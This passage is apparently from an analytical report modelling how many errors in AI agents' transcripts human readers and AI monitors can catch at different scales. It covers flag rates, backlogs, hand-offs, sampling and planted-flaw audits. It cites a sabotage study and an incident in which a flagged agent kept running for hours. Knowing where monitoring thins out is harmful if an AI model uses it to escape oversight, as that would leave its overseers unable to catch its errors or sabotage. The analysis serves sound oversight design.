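Suppose a missed error leads to 40 hours of work, and fixing one that a reader caught takes ten minutes. With κ at 43 minutes, the break-even rate is 43 ÷ 2,390, or 1.8%. This rate doesn't depend on the number of transcripts. If 3% of transcripts contain such an error, reading another one is worthwhile whether the office has 300 or 3 million, and the larger office should hire more readers. If only 0.1% do, reading transcripts at random to catch errors takes more time than it saves at any scale.

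The formula also requires readers to know the error rate. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of the briefs had an error, but the true rate was 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People who trust an agent too much may also check too little.

### Adding an AI monitor

Suppose the office adds a monitor that has a recall of 80% and flags one transcript in 1,000. At 3 million transcripts it produces 3,000 flags, and the five readers get through 300 of them, or 10%:

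share caught = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4%

That is 800 times what they would catch by reading transcripts at random. The calculation assumes that the 300 flags they read contain a tenth of the real errors among all 3,000 flags. The next table assumes that readers start with the flags and use any remaining time for other transcripts.

| Transcripts per week | Share caught by random reading | Share caught with the monitor |
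|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 41% |
| 300,000 | 0.05% | 40% |
| 3 million | 0.005% | 4% |
| 30 million | 0.0005% | 0.4% |

The monitor keeps the share of errors caught near 40% until there are 300,000 transcripts. After that, the readers can't keep up with the flags, and the share falls as fast as it did without a monitor.

The table applies only if at most one transcript in 800 contains an error, because a monitor that flags 3,000 of 3 million transcripts can't reach 80% recall if errors are more common. If one transcript in 100 contained an error, 30,000 transcripts would have errors, and the flags could cover at most 10% of them. Even if every flag were correct, the readers would catch only 0.5% of the errors.

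People would catch more errors if the monitor ranked its flags by how suspicious they were. If the top 300 flags contained half of the real errors it flagged, people would catch 20% of all errors instead of 4%.

Readers also have to believe the flags. In the sabotage study cited by Long and colleagues, 56% of developers accepted malicious code even after a monitor explicitly warned them. That is much better than 94%, and it suggests the 50% in the calculation isn't unreasonable for flagged transcripts. But false alarms lead readers to ignore warnings, and if one run in 10,000 is bad, only 8% of the 3,000 flags are real.

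Unread flags also pile up, by 2,700 a week in the example. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at Anthropic's normal pace of about 50 reviews a week, though the company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

### What hand-offs between agents change

When one agent passes an error to the next, several transcripts may show it. If readers open a share c of all transcripts at random, and k transcripts each give them a chance d of noticing the error, the chance that they catch it is:

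P(catch) = 1 − (1 − c × d)^k

With 3,000 transcripts, c × d is 5%. An error visible in five transcripts then has a 23% chance of discovery.

But dividing a job among five agents also produces five transcripts. If the office runs 3,000 jobs this way, it has 15,000 transcripts and can read only 2% of them. The chance of catching an error that is visible in all five is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, nearly the same as with one agent per job. The pipeline improves detection only if its transcripts are quicker to read.

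Later transcripts may also repeat an error without any sign that it is one, as with the €84 chair price. If readers can recognize an error in only one of the five transcripts, they have a 1% chance of catching it.

Errors that readers can see only by comparing two transcripts are even harder to catch. If readers choose 10% of transcripts at random, they read both in only 1% of cases and catch 0.5% of such errors instead of 5%. If an office instead chooses 10% of jobs at random and reads every transcript from each, it reads both in 10% of cases in the same number of hours.

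In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors typically passed through five recorded links before the failure, often as a false belief that one agent sent to another. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so a careful reader would often have had something to find. No agent acted on the evidence in 88% of those runs. In about a fifth of one system's runs, the managing agent had given its team a garbled or different version of the task, so a reader would have needed the user's original request to see the mistake. These figures come from a model's annotations, which people haven't checked, although 59% of the starting points it chose were within one step of those that human experts had blamed.

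Hand-offs also let an error spread before anyone reads the transcript. If each agent passes its result to two others and each hand-off takes ten minutes, a single mistake reaches 126 more agents within an hour. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, which is quick for a small team but too slow to stop the error from spreading.

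Stopping a run can take hours even when the monitor works well. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The 4% in the example includes errors that readers find only after the damage is done, so the share they catch in time is lower.

### Sampling to measure errors

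Reading 300 transcripts out of 3 million catches almost none of the errors, but it can show the office what kinds of errors its agents make. If a fault occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that readers find at least one example among n random transcripts is:

P(at least one find) = 1 − (1 − d × p)^n

If readers check 300 transcripts and have a 50% chance of noticing a fault in each transcript that contains it, they have a 78% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of runs. The total number of transcripts makes practically no difference as long as it is much larger than 300.

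| How often the fault occurs | Chance of finding it in one week | In ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 78% | nearly 100% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 14% | 78% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 1.5% | 14% |

Finding one error can prevent many others, because the office can correct the cause. Suppose agents overlook quantity conditions on prices in 1% of 3 million weekly runs, causing 30,000 errors a week. The readers would catch one or two of them. If they then added an instruction to check price conditions, and it worked, they would prevent far more errors than they could catch by reading.

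Estimating how common a fault is takes more care, because readers miss some cases and report others that aren't real. If readers find the fault in 0.5% of transcripts and catch half of the cases, the true rate is about 1%. If their detection rate could be between 39% and 65%, the true rate could be between 0.8% and 1.3%, before allowing for chance. False alarms are a bigger problem. At the 8% rate that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with plain transcripts, 300 transcripts would produce about 24 false reports and one or two real ones, so somebody would have to check every report before counting it.

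Finding no errors in a set of transcripts is weak evidence that a rare error is absent. Lijo gives a standard rule that about 3 ÷ q checks must all find no error before one can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000 runs, readers who never miss an error would need to check 30,000 transcripts. Readers who catch half of the errors would need to check 60,000, which would take five readers almost four years.

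Dubois and colleagues recommend reading more of any rare category that matters. Suppose 5% of the office's transcripts involve payments, and 1% of those contain a certain fault. A random sample of 300 transcripts includes about 15 that involve payments, which gives a 7% chance of finding the fault. If half of the 300 involve payments, the chance rises to 53%. The office then has to adjust for the extra payment transcripts when it estimates its overall error rate.

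Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies measure the whole system by planting flaws throughout their agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' live X-ray pictures. If the true catch rate is 4%, an office that plants 100 errors should expect to catch only four, so it would need several rounds for a useful estimate. Planting 1,000 at once would add about 800 flags to the 3,000 and leave readers less time for real errors.

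### What readable transcripts add at each scale

Measured gains in detection from showing people transcripts or reasoning range from zero, in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, to about 11 percentage points, among students who judged edits to an agent's skills. We can roughly estimate the value of legibility at each scale by multiplying that gain by coverage, and also by the monitor's recall where readers depend on a monitor.

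| Transcripts per week | Added by legibility, random reading | Added by legibility, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0–11 points | 0–11 points |
| 3,000 | 0–1.1 points | 0–9 points |
| 300,000 | 0–0.01 points | 0–9 points |
| 3 million | 0–0.001 points | 0–0.9 points |

These figures assume that checking the final output takes as long as reading the transcript. Suppose instead that checking an output takes ten minutes and catches 39% of errors, while reading a transcript takes half an hour and catches 50%. With 300 runs a week, the office should read the transcripts. But if it has 3 million runs with an error in each, its readers would catch 351 errors by checking 900 outputs, and 150 by reading 300 transcripts in the same time. With a large backlog, the number of errors caught per hour matters more than the detection rate. The students who judged edits were slightly faster with transcripts,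 but they probably only skimmed them.

Clearer transcripts could also speed up reading. If errors are rare, nearly all reading time goes to correct runs, so to save much time, a display has to make those quicker to approve. The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't make approval faster. People who accepted a right answer took 211 seconds with it and 208 with the plain transcript.

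At large scale, transcripts are probably more useful to AI monitors than to people. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that stores every step in an organized record. They took 50 claims from its final report, made 25 of them false, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. The auditor's F1 was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone. These scores imply that it found at least 93% of the false claims with the record and roughly 15% to 31% without it.

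If a monitor's recall fell from 80% to 31% without transcripts, people at the office with 3 million runs would catch about 1.6% of errors instead of 4%. That 2.4-point loss is larger than the 0.9 points that making transcripts more legible to people could add. But the experiment favors transcripts because the false claims were designed to contradict the record. A mistake in both the record and the report would be much harder to find.

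Even a complete record can be hard for an AI auditor to use. Using the logs of another research system, only three of six auditors noticed an inflated figure, because the summary referred to the file containing the true figure but didn't state it.

Queen and colleagues also gave people an hour to find planted errors in a research paper. Four people with the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while four who also had the full record and an AI assistant to search it found an average of 3.5. The difference is large even for such small groups, but it's unclear how much of it came from the record and how much from the assistant.

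### The assumptions that matter most

The table below starts from the case of the office with 3 million transcripts, the monitor and a 4% catch rate, and changes one input at a time. The monitors' measured recall and false-alarm rates come from tests where flaws were common.

| Input | Range | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transcripts flagged | 16% to 0.1% | 0.03% to 4% |
| Share of the flagged errors in the 300 transcripts people read | 10% to 100% | 4% to 40% |
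| Minutes per transcript | 120 to 14 | 1% to 9% |
| Monitor's recall | 17% to 93% | 0.9% to 4.7% |
| People's detection rate | 17% to 65% | 1.4% to 5.2% |

The share of transcripts flagged affects the result most, followed by how well the monitor ranks its flags. Flagging even 3% of transcripts, which matches the lowest false-alarm rate among the monitors tested against human graders, would give the office about 90,000 flags and reduce the share caught to 0.13%. Raising people's detection rate from 50% to 65% adds about one percentage point, so making transcripts much more readable would help less than having the monitor put the right 300 at the top of the list.

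All these calculations multiply rates as if they were independent, which they probably aren't. The errors a monitor flags may also be the ones people notice most easily. If so, people would catch more than half of the flagged errors they read, and the 4% would be too low. The errors the monitor misses would also be harder than average for people to notice, so random reading would catch fewer of them than the formula predicts.
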